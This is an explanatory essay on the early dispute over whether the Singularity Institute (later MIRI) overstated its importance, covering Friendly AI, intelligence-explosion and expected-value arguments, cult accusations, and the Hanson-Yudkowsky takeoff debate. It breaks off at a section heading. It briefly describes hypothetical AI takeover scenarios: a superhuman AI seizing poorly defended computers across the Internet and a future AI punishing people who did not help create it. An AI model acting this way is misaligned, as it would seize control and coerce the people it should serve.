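# The early dispute over whether the Singularity Institute overstated its own importance

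## The Singularity Institute and its claim about the world's most important task

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It used that name from 2000 until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder and best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that such machines could wipe out humanity unless someone first worked out how to give them the right goals, and that almost nobody was trying. From about 2003, critics asked whether an organisation with a handful of staff was right to claim that it was working on the most important task in the world. Some called it quackery or a cult. Others agreed that the danger was real but doubted the organisation, its members' reasoning, or Yudkowsky's opinion of himself.

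### The institute from 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings until 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders at first wanted such a machine soon, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superhuman machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and his work shifted from speed to safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later gave the institute money, describes the founding mission more modestly, as helping humanity prepare for the arrival of such machines. An organisation claims a much larger role for itself if it means to build the decisive machine than if it means to prepare others for it. As late as 2011, the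 staff still spoke of assembling a team to build one.

For years the institute had very little money. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no tie to the institute, went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that it had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the following winter the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000. By 2007 three donors, including Thiel, gave a combined $323,000. Reinhart had expected many small donors but found that the institute depended heavily on a few rich ones. He also found a theft of $118,803 in 2009 and reserves that would not cover a year's spending. He still judged the finances sound and decided to donate, but he asked how donors could check whether the institute's research lowered any risk,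 which tax filings cannot show.

Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took notes on a conversation with the institute's staff that February. The institute then spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. The notes list four full-time salaries, from $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000, and a programme of visiting fellows who received room and board and, in a few cases, $1,500 a month. When asked whether much more money would mean much more work, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more, though a project to build a safe superhuman machine might one day cost several million dollars a year.

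The public knew the institute mainly through the Singularity Summit and LessWrong. The Summit was an annual conference on the future of technology that the institute started at Stanford University in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The institute began charging for admission in 2008, and by 2010 the Summit made a surplus. LessWrong was a forum on rationality that the institute founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had spent several years failing to interest people in his problem and had concluded that they first needed to learn how to weigh evidence, compare very large and very small quantities, and notice their own biases. He explained these skills in a long series of essays, the Sequences, and the institute grew faster after he had written them. LessWrong therefore served partly to teach future supporters. Most of the dispute over the institute also took place there, so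 many of the critics used methods of reasoning they had learned from Yudkowsky.

At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organization, and agreed to give up its own name. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) counted more than 30 published research papers and announced that the institute would spend a much larger share of its money on research from then on. The institute changed its name in January, and MIRI (2013) said it did so to avoid confusion with Singularity University.

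### Friendly AI and the three schools of Singularity thought

Friendly AI was the institute's term for a superhuman AI whose goals are provably compatible with human values. The designer has to get the content of those goals right, and Yudkowsky thought that getting them slightly wrong could be almost as bad as failing completely. In his example, a civilisation that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might settle on a single best experience and repeat it for ever.

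The goals must also survive while the machine rewrites its own code, perhaps millions of times. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to guaranteeing this. It implies that no consistent formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove that whatever it proves is true. If a machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will be trustworthy, it cannot approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, because it cannot prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy. Yudkowsky was working on this class of problem in 2011 and had no solution.

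The urgency came from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Machines would improve their own design, the improved machines would be better at design, and machine intelligence would rise very fast. Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement leads to an average of half an improvement more, the series dies out, and one initial improvement yields two in all. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The economist Robin Hanson expected a more gradual process spread over many places, according to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are the differences between a singularity*.

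Yudkowsky complained that people used "Singularity" to mean different things. He distinguished three schools, which the mathematician John Baez also presented to his readers when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011. Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045. The Event Horizon school follows the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who coined the term in this sense. It holds that technology will soon produce minds greater than ours. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after that, because foreseeing what a better mind will do requires being equally intelligent. The Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky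 himself.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curves for computing power to 2099 means assuming that superhuman minds will neither make prediction unreliable nor speed up progress, which contradicts both Vinge and Good. In practice, the future arrives more or less on schedule if Kurzweil is right, but if Yudkowsky is right it depends on the goals of the first machine to pass the threshold, which people could get right or wrong. Yudkowsky was also much less willing to name a date. When pressed for one in 2011, he said that his behaviour implied a median of about 2030, and that he would be astonished if it took another century.

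Outsiders often missed the distinction. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan recalled that a filmed conversation with Yudkowsky in 2008 went badly because Horgan had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was easy to make, since Yudkowsky's employer had "Singularity" in its name and ran a conference that Kurzweil had helped to start.

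### From a possible machine to the most important task

It takes at least seven steps of reasoning to get from the possibility of superhuman AI to the conclusions that preventing extinction by AI is the most important thing anyone can do and that a particular charity is the place to send money. The possibility alone does not establish the first conclusion, and it gives even less support to the second.

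1. Human brains do not mark the upper limit of intelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky reckoned that physics allows a mind a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. (About the world.)
2. A machine of more than human ability could improve its own design, and the improvements could compound. (About the world.)
3. Such a machine will keep the goals it starts with. Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's illustration, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Only a tiny part of the range of possible goals has room for what humans care about, so a machine built without close attention to its goals would probably be fatal. (About the world.)
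4. Extinction would be worse, by an enormous factor, than any disaster from which humanity could recover. (A judgment of value.)
5. Work done in advance can lower the risk, and so few people do it that one more researcher or one more dollar achieves more here than in a crowded field. (About the world.)
6. The Singularity Institute is able to do this work and makes better use of the money than anyone else who might receive it. (About the organisation.)
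7. Certain people at the institute are so hard to replace that the outcome may turn on them. (About persons.)

Yudkowsky argued largely from the shortage of people working on Friendly AI. When Baez asked him about leaving pure mathematics to work on the ecological crisis, Yudkowsky advised against it. He said one should multiply the scope of a problem by the difference one more person would make, and then by one's own fitness for the work, and that environmentalism already had millions of people. If the numbers were reversed, with ten environmentalists and millions of people working on Friendly AI, he could imagine sending the next dollar to the environment. He thought feelings were no guide to such choices. In one survey, people offered an average of $80 in extra taxes to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000.

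Baez replied that this was ably argued but, as far as anyone on LessWrong could tell, continued his previous work. In the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, one commenter accepted that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) outweighs everything else in principle, but found the step from principle to practice "very murky". Almost any large event has some influence on existential risk, and the commenter gave global warming and the American intervention in Libya as examples. This is a fair objection. It concerns whether anyone can tell which present action reduces the danger, and by how much, rather than the scope of the problem.

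The judgment of value in the fourth step is based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one charity is certain to save 100 lives, while another has one chance in a thousand of saving a million and otherwise saves nobody. Their expected values are 100 lives and 1,000 lives, so the second charity is better by this measure. If its chance is really one in 100,000, its expected value falls to 10 lives and the first charity is better. The comparison therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure in a case without precedent.

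The philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied this kind of calculation to the whole human future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that advanced technology could sustain a very large number of happy lives in the accessible part of the universe, and that each year of delay in getting there loses a year's worth of those lives. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should nevertheless put safety first, rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years. On these premises, Bostrom wrote, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

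By the same arithmetic, nearly every other concern is minor in comparison. A catastrophe might, for example, set civilisation back 10,000 years without ending it. Making that catastrophe ten percentage points less likely would avoid 1,000 years of expected delay, which on Bostrom's exchange rate is only as valuable as reducing existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

This argument assumes that the lives of people who do not yet exist count as fully as the lives of people who do, and that failing to bring happy people into existence is a loss of the same kind as the death of people already here. Many people reject this view because they think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never come to exist in distant galaxies are not harmed. Extinction still matters on their view. With seven billion people alive, roughly the population in 2011, one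 percentage point of extinction risk means 70 million expected deaths. But work on AI would then have to be weighed against work on disease, war and poverty, and a very small chance of preventing extinction would not automatically outweigh them. Bostrom's reasoning also does not by itself single out AI, since a reader who accepts all of it could still put engineered pandemics or nuclear war first.

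### Three separate claims

Both sides of the dispute often conflated three claims. The first is that preventing AI-caused extinction is the most important task there is. The second is that the Singularity Institute is the best way, or an unusually good way, to do it. The third is that a particular person is indispensable to the task, or among the most important people in history.

The cause may matter most even if the institute is a poor way to serve it. Perhaps nobody can do useful work so long before anyone knows what the machines will look like, or perhaps a university department would do it better. Karnofsky came close to this position in 2011. He told the staff he accepted that AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly AI, if it came first, would do astronomical good. But he was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach.

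The institute may likewise be the best available means even if nobody in it is indispensable. A hospital can be the best in its region even if any one of its surgeons could retire without it closing. To establish that Yudkowsky is indispensable, one would have to know what the others would do without him, and his own statements on that point are mixed. He once named the people who would have to carry on if he died, a remark that critics took up. He also said he had watched a younger collaborator take thirty seconds to prove a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

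Confidence falls quickly along such a chain of claims. To use invented figures, someone might give the claim about the cause a probability of 50 per cent, the institute a 10 per cent chance of being the best means if the cause is right, and a particular person a 10 per cent chance of being indispensable if both of those hold. The probability that all three are true is then half of one per cent. A person who holds these numbers can take the danger very seriously and still find the talk of heroes hard to take seriously.

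A prior is the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. If one in every thousand small groups that announce a solution to a great problem turns out to be right, the prior for the next such group is 0.1 per cent. How far a piece of evidence should move that figure depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If half of the groups that are right win the support of a respected expert, and one in twenty of the groups that are wrong do too, the ratio is ten. An expert's support then changes the odds from 1 to 999 into 10 to 999. The probability rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, which is a large change, but the group is still very probably wrong.

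The same evidence can support one of these claims much more strongly than another. Karnofsky asked the institute for patents, publications or commercial products, which a team of rare ability would be much more likely to produce than an ordinary one. A good publication record would have made it more likely that the staff were as capable as they believed. But it would have provided almost no evidence about whether AI threatens extinction, because able people publish good papers whether or not it does.

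## The charges of quackery and cultishness

From 2007 on, writers outside the institute compared talk of the Singularity to a religion, a cult or quack medicine. Most were criticizing Kurzweil or the whole movement, and some hardly mentioned the institute. Their charges therefore affect the three claims to different degrees. The claim about the cause is hard to defend if superhuman machines are centuries away, but condescension on Yudkowsky's part would count at most against his fitness to lead.

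### Doubts about the forecast

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in response to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death, and he granted that people might build superhuman AI within a century. But he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change. His main argument came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that has to be answered first. Aaronson thought anyone who wanted to build a human-level AI should do the same.

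He gave four further reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. A few able people were already thinking about the subject, so others had less need to. The Doomsday Argument, which holds that we should not expect to be among the very first humans who will ever live, made him wary of assuming a long and glorious future. And his own work in AI, which included programming football-playing robots at Cornell, had shown him that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia.

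Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Astronomers can be fairly sure there is no shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because they know what it takes, he argued, but nobody understood AI that well. He added that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, wrote that he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

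This is a good reply to anyone confident that AI will arrive late, but it doesn't support an early date. It also doesn't answer Aaronson's main argument, because someone with no idea when AI will arrive may still do better to start with an easier question. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, responded to that argument by saying that Yudkowsky had already begun to reduce the goal to exact problems, such as how the preferences of the first superhuman machine should relate to those of everyone alive at the time. In 2008, however, finding an exact problem was still only a hope.

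Aaronson saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, and the institute had only a few people. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether more were needed. Yudkowsky thought the shortage of researchers made each additional one unusually valuable, while Aaronson thought that because a few people were already working on the problem, everyone else was free to do other things.

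Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money, called the Singularity an incoherent and basically religious idea. He argued that exponential growth cannot last, because computing needs matter, and the amount of matter an expanding civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. But Good's intelligence explosion also stops at a physical limit, and one of Szabo's readers pointed out that computing power could double many more times before reaching it.

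Szabo's argument from specialisation is harder to answer. Machines overtook people at one narrow skill at a time, first arithmetic, then bookkeeping and typesetting, and he expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the market. If he was right, there might never be a single machine whose goals mattered as much as Yudkowsky feared. A commenter objected that a machine able to do whatever an average person does at a computer would transform the economy, whether or not people called it generally intelligent. That is true, but a machine could transform the economy without coming close to causing human extinction.

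In August 2010, the biologist P. Z. Myers criticized a narrower claim, Kurzweil's argument that the genome contains the design of the brain, so the genome's size limits how much anyone must learn to copy a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is smaller than many computer programs. Myers compared the argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that it takes little information to write all the software that runs on it. LessWrong users disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. Kurzweil's limit may well hold for the instructions, but a short set of instructions can be extremely hard to interpret. To derive a brain from a genome, one would also have to work out how proteins and cells interact in a growing body.

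Even if Myers was entirely right, he had refuted only one of Kurzweil's arguments. Yudkowsky did not rely on it, and he had told Aaronson's readers that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for predicting AI.

### The movement as a religion

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology, meaning promises that technology would abolish ageing, scarcity or the limits of human intelligence. A commenter known as Utilitarian summarised Carrico's views in ten points under Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007) and answered most of them. According to this summary, Carrico gave less weight than Bostrom to existential risk and more to present problems, and he thought superhuman AI less feasible than Utilitarian did. Both views count against the claim about the cause's importance.

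In Utilitarian's account, Carrico accepted that doctors might one day prevent ageing, but he thought announcing this as a goal did harm, partly because it reminded people of quack anti-ageing products. Utilitarian replied that campaigners for particular diseases, such as cancer and HIV, had succeeded in changing research priorities. The worry in this exchange was that advocates who sound like quacks damage honest research, not that the institute was selling a fake cure. LessWrong users later had a similar worry about the institute.

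According to the summary, Carrico also called believers in the Singularity religious cultists who looked forward to the end of the world, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. Utilitarian granted some similarity in motive, but observed that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, and that one has to examine the medicines to find out which works.

A commenter called jimf replied that nobody inside the movement was examining its ideas impartially, "because of the cultism". He quoted Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad's book *The Guru Papers*, which defines a cult as a group whose leader is considered infallible and may not be challenged. He also called the movement's technological projections extremely dubious. When Utilitarian asked which ones he meant, jimf described a 2004 post by Michael Wilson, then an insider at the institute. In it, Wilson blamed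 himself for almost destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI. jimf recalled that nobody on the mailing list had seemed to find this outrageous, and he inferred that the institute's followers thought a lone amateur might build an AI by accident. He was relying on memory and declined to look the post up.

Utilitarian agreed that the chance of anyone building an AI over Christmas was close to zero. He also denied that there was a single guru, since Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised one another's ideas. He conceded that Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had some overly uncritical fans.

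Utilitarian had written that the institute would have a substantial chance of success only if it attracted a significant part of the world's best relevant brainpower, in which case Yudkowsky's own later contributions would be relatively unimportant. Jimf quoted only the first part of this sentence and asked whether he realised how much it sounded like "cultspeak". Utilitarian went on to say that he regarded none of the people involved as indispensable. His support for the institute was provisional, and if he came to think less of their competence, he would look elsewhere, for example by trying to endow university chairs in machine ethics.

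Jimf also quoted Bertrand Russell, who defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. Russell advised people to act only on what is probably true wherever a mistake would be disastrous, giving the example of burning heretics. Utilitarian objected that this rule would rule out nearly all political action and medical research, because one person's chance of changing the outcome is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. He counted mistakes in these areas as deadly because the same money could have paid for treatments known to work. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save someone, and under that distinction Russell's rule does not forbid donating to the institute. The rule applies much better to the institute's hope of one day building a superhuman machine itself, because a mistake there could kill people who had never agreed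 to the attempt.

Other critics focused on Yudkowsky's manner. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, covered his talk on cognitive biases at that year's Singularity Summit in New York and found him unnecessarily condescending. Yudkowsky had asked why the nation spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and had concluded that people were crazy. The journal objected that people disagree about which threats are existential, and that only politics and persuasion can settle the question because it involves values. It also argued that Yudkowsky's picture of human beings as irrational was too simple, and that a society that spent all its money on preventing extinction would lose sight of what it lived for.

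The objection about football fails because Yudkowsky was complaining about the proportion of money and did not ask for all of it. The objection about values is partly right. Whether a particular machine would kill everyone is a question of fact, and a vote can't change the answer. But how much living people should give up to reduce a small risk is a question of values, which AI experts have no special authority to decide. In a later comment, the writer also claimed that philosophers had shown decades ago that this "hyper-rational project" was impossible, but did not name the philosophers or give their argument.

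Aaronson heard the same complaint about manner in 2009, after he and Yudkowsky debated the Singularity and quantum mechanics on video. One of his readers found Yudkowsky pushy, and another recalled that Horgan had more or less called the movement a technology cult. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson admitted that Yudkowsky's tone had sometimes bothered him too. But he refused to ignore what a person was saying just because the person reminded him of "a snotty, know-it-all little kid". He pointed out that someone explaining evolution to a creationist would probably sound just as exasperated.

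Aaronson thought the Singularity was far less well established than evolution. But he thought it sensible for someone to be "really, really obsessed" with it if they believed that it was near and that present action had even a fighting chance of affecting it in predictable ways. He therefore disputed Yudkowsky's premises but found his behaviour reasonable given them.

### LessWrong users and the cult checklists

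In the summer of 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superhuman AI might punish people who had known it was possible but not done enough to bring it about. Yudkowsky rebuked him harshly and deleted the post because he thought spreading the idea could do harm, and Roko left the forum.

In August, soon after the affair, a graduate student in mathematics argued in the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that Yudkowsky's grander statements put people off the cause. In the discussion, one user said that a newcomer who read about the deletion would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". Another said he had lowered his estimate of the institute's chances and was seriously considering whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy.

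Someone then claimed that the movement fitted none of the seven cult checklists listed on Wikipedia, even though anti-cult activists had every reason to make them broad. A user who disagreed applied two of the checklists to LessWrong, including one with six criteria by the sociologist Eileen Barker. The table gives the user's findings and a second user's objections.

| Barker's criterion | First user's finding | Second user's objection |
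|---|---|---|
| The movement cuts itself off from society | Hard to argue, though some members worried about finding a sufficiently "rationalist" partner | None |
| Members depend on it for their view of reality | Yes: many could not follow the mathematics but trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions | None |
| Others make members' important decisions | Yes: people signed up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson | Most posters had probably not signed up, and readers voted for comments that disagreed |
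| It draws sharp lines between "us" and "them" that nobody may discuss | Yes: posts in favour of religious belief were unwelcome | Users had discussed religion, and they respected the work of the religious mathematician Robert Aumann |
| The leader claims divine authority | No, though "some would credit Eliezer with trying to become or create God" | None |
| It concentrates on one goal | Obviously | None: this was the only criterion that applied strongly |

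The first user concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult by Barker's standard. The second thought two to four of the six criteria applied.

They disagreed even more over the eight-item list by Shirley Harrison, a writer on cults. The first user found a leader with a special mission, a conviction that everyone else was wrong, and a kind of scripture in the Sequences, which members told every opponent to read. He found no deceptive recruitment or misuse of money, but he counted the item on unpaid labour that enriches the leader, because volunteers worked for the institute and it paid Yudkowsky. The second user replied that by this reasoning anyone who promotes the charity they work for is running a cult. He counted between two and six items, none of them strong, and concluded "probably not a cult".

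The claims about pay could be checked. The second user offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky earned far more than researchers at comparable non-profits, which he tentatively defined as two standard deviations above their average. Another user looked up the institute's tax form and found that it had paid Yudkowsky $88,610 in 2008, about 28 per cent more than the 2009 median income of $69,000 in Redwood City, where he lived. This did not settle the bet, because nobody had looked up what comparable researchers earned. But it was a professional's salary in an expensive region, far less than the fortune a leader might make by exploiting his followers.

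Two people who knew the forum well reached opposite verdicts using the same lists, and one of them could only narrow his count on Harrison's list to five possible totals. Applying the lists depends heavily on judgment, and counting gives every item the same weight. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 per cent of cults and 80 per cent of ordinary campaigning groups concentrate on one goal. A "yes" on that item has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it raises a 10 per cent probability that a group is a cult to about 12 per cent. Suppose also that half of all cults have a leader who claims divine authority, and almost no ordinary group does. A "no" on that item cuts the same 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. Almost any determined charity would meet the only criterion that both users thought LessWrong clearly met.

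One user thought the discussion itself was evidence against a cult, because many others joined in as soon as one person criticised the institute. Another answered that cults do not necessarily lack critics. Cults can have outside critics, but these critics were regular users of a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, and some of them were questioning his sanity. By Kramer and Alstad's definition, this is strong evidence against a cult, since people plainly did challenge the leader. The deletion is evidence for one, because Yudkowsky could remove an idea from the forum on his own judgment, even if he could not stop people from complaining about it.

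Neither checklist covers whether a group's beliefs are true, so a commune led by a tyrant could be right to fear nuclear war, and a pleasant, open-minded club could be wrong about everything. A finding that the institute was a cult would still matter to anyone who relied on its members' word. If ten people agree because they all trust Yudkowsky, their agreement is little more evidence than his opinion alone, whereas it is stronger evidence if each of them has examined the argument. The finding would therefore count heavily against the claim about the organisation, but it would count against the claim about the cause only to the extent that someone had believed it on the institute's authority. GiveWell (2010) had already separated the two claims in June, when it regretted that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

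### The argument from resemblance to religion

In another LessWrong discussion, a user explained the impression of a doomsday cult as "pattern completion". People notice a few familiar features, such as a coming catastrophe and a small group that hopes to prevent it, and fill in the rest from religions they know. They then suppose, for instance, that believers in the Singularity expect only believers to be saved. When someone asked whether anybody really thought this, another user quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had said that believers hoped for an afterlife because they would be "on the inside track". One participant had met a man at a Bay Area gathering who thought that only those who had helped develop the technology would deserve to benefit from it, though he did not quite say that everyone else would be left out. Nobody in the discussion named a believer who expected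 only believers to be saved, or produced evidence that the institute taught this.

Many religions threaten unbelievers with damnation, which gives each person a private reason to join. The institute's actual position gives no such reason, because an AI disaster would kill donors and scoffers alike, and a Friendly AI would benefit both. A selfish person could let others pay for the work and lose nothing. Another user made this point by comparing AI to an asteroid. It weakens the suspicion that the institute was frightening people into giving, because a donation would hardly change the donor's own chance of survival.

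Roko's idea would have supplied the missing threat, a private punishment for people who knew and did not help, and one critic promptly wrote that the community now had a doctrine of eternal damnation. But Yudkowsky suppressed the idea, while a leader who wanted to raise money through fear would have had reason to spread it. The deletion is better evidence that he took a strange idea seriously and handled it badly than that he was running a fraud.

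Another argument from resemblance does not depend on anyone's dishonesty. The people who found organisations to prevent a catastrophe are mostly those who think it most likely. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a risk that is really 1 per cent, and ten of them, through honest error, arrive at 20 per cent. If those ten found an organisation, it will warn of a risk twenty times too large. A LessWrong critic argued similarly that groups which warn of doom are poor sources for its probability, and added that they also have an interest in exaggerating it. Defenders replied that the institute was a very bad way to make money, since it attracted public ridicule and probably raised less than charities for saving earthworms. This answers the suspicion of greed but not the selection argument, which one of the critic's opponents accepted. It is sensible to discount the institute's own estimate and look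 for estimates by people who did not choose their careers because of the risk.

The appeal of end-of-the-world stories is also a poor guide to whether a particular warning is sound. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown as stories, but that this has little to do with why climate scientists expect catastrophes. It adds that almost no expert in the 1970s predicted an ice age, a favourite example of failed prophecy, and that most scientific papers on the subject predicted warming. But the essay finds it probably too soon to judge whether experts who expect disaster from AI are responding to good evidence.

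## Could one small team decide the future?

The case for the Singularity Institute's importance depends on how superhuman AI arrives. Someone can reject every charge of cultishness and accept that AI may cause human extinction, yet still have no reason to think the institute important. If one project's machine improves itself so fast that within weeks it can do more than the rest of the world combined, its goals will determine the future, and the few people who know how to choose those goals could matter more than any government. If thousands of firms each improve AI a little and copy one another's advances, no single project will determine much, and a handful of theorists will matter about as much as any other small research group.

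People in the dispute called a sudden leap by one project a local takeoff. A local takeoff would make it possible for the institute to play a decisive role, but the institute would still have to build the winning machine itself or persuade the winner to use its theory. Bill Hibbard, Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel all took AI seriously, but each had a different doubt. Hibbard doubted that the institute could do either, Hanson doubted that there would be a single winner, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could work out the necessary theory in advance.

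### Hibbard on rivals and governments

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, began arguing with the institute's supporters in 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) responded to Yudkowsky's proposal that the first superhuman machine should work out what humanity would collectively want and act on that. Yudkowsky hoped this would leave people no reason to fight over the machine's design. Hibbard read the proposal as advising people to ignore politics because malicious and well-meaning designers were equally likely to build an unfriendly machine. If so, he reasoned, safety depended on the institute building AI first.

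He found this hard to imagine, because the institute's competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it came first, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He gave the example of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and was treated this way because his work threatened the government's ability to break foreign codes.

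Hibbard also saw a gap in the plan. If the machine found no stable collective wish, it would not create superhuman minds, but nothing would stop other people from creating them. If the institute then went into politics to stop those people, it would probably lose, because voters would benefit so much from more intelligent machines. He concluded that the theory would have "no real impact on the future".

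The argument about well-funded rivals assumes that AI depends more on large resources than on a few deep insights, and in 2005 nobody knew whether that was true. The argument about governments doesn't need that assumption, but Davida's case only partly supports that argument. Hibbard himself added that cryptographers later published so much that the government more or less gave up trying to suppress their work. A state might be able to seize a small group's discovery but not keep it secret for long, and either way the group would not decide the outcome alone.

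An SL4 member replied to Hibbard in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Samantha, 2003) that the public did not deserve his trust, because most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. This may be a reason to fear what voters would choose, but it doesn't help a small group that wants to decide without them, because governments can intervene uninvited.

### Hanson's imaginary tool company

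Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Hanson based his estimate on the economics of growth. His separate argument, the leverage penalty, lowers the prior probability of any claim to be uniquely placed to affect very many people.

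Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Real tools do improve one another, but Hanson said these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

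The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, but he argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

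Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. A mouse makes a programmer faster but does not change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system making the improvements. This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure is not evidence against a local takeoff, but the argument provides no example of one.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller when competitors leak information, share standards and buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. He added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the Internet and then defend them against other AIs.

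Hanson thought that the lead innovators gained over everyone else had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but nobody came to own farming or industry nearly as completely. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. He counted perhaps four jumps to a faster mode of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, a fifth jump would be well overdue within a century. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in between a week and a month.

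Hanson also expected a very fast change, though he did not expect one team to control it. But a lead matters more when growth is faster. If capability doubles every month, a team three months ahead of its rivals is eight times as capable. If it doubles every week, the same lead of thirteen weeks makes the team about 8,000 times as capable. Hanson's two forecasts are therefore consistent only if discoveries spread within weeks, or if no team can grow that fast without trading with everyone else.

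### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

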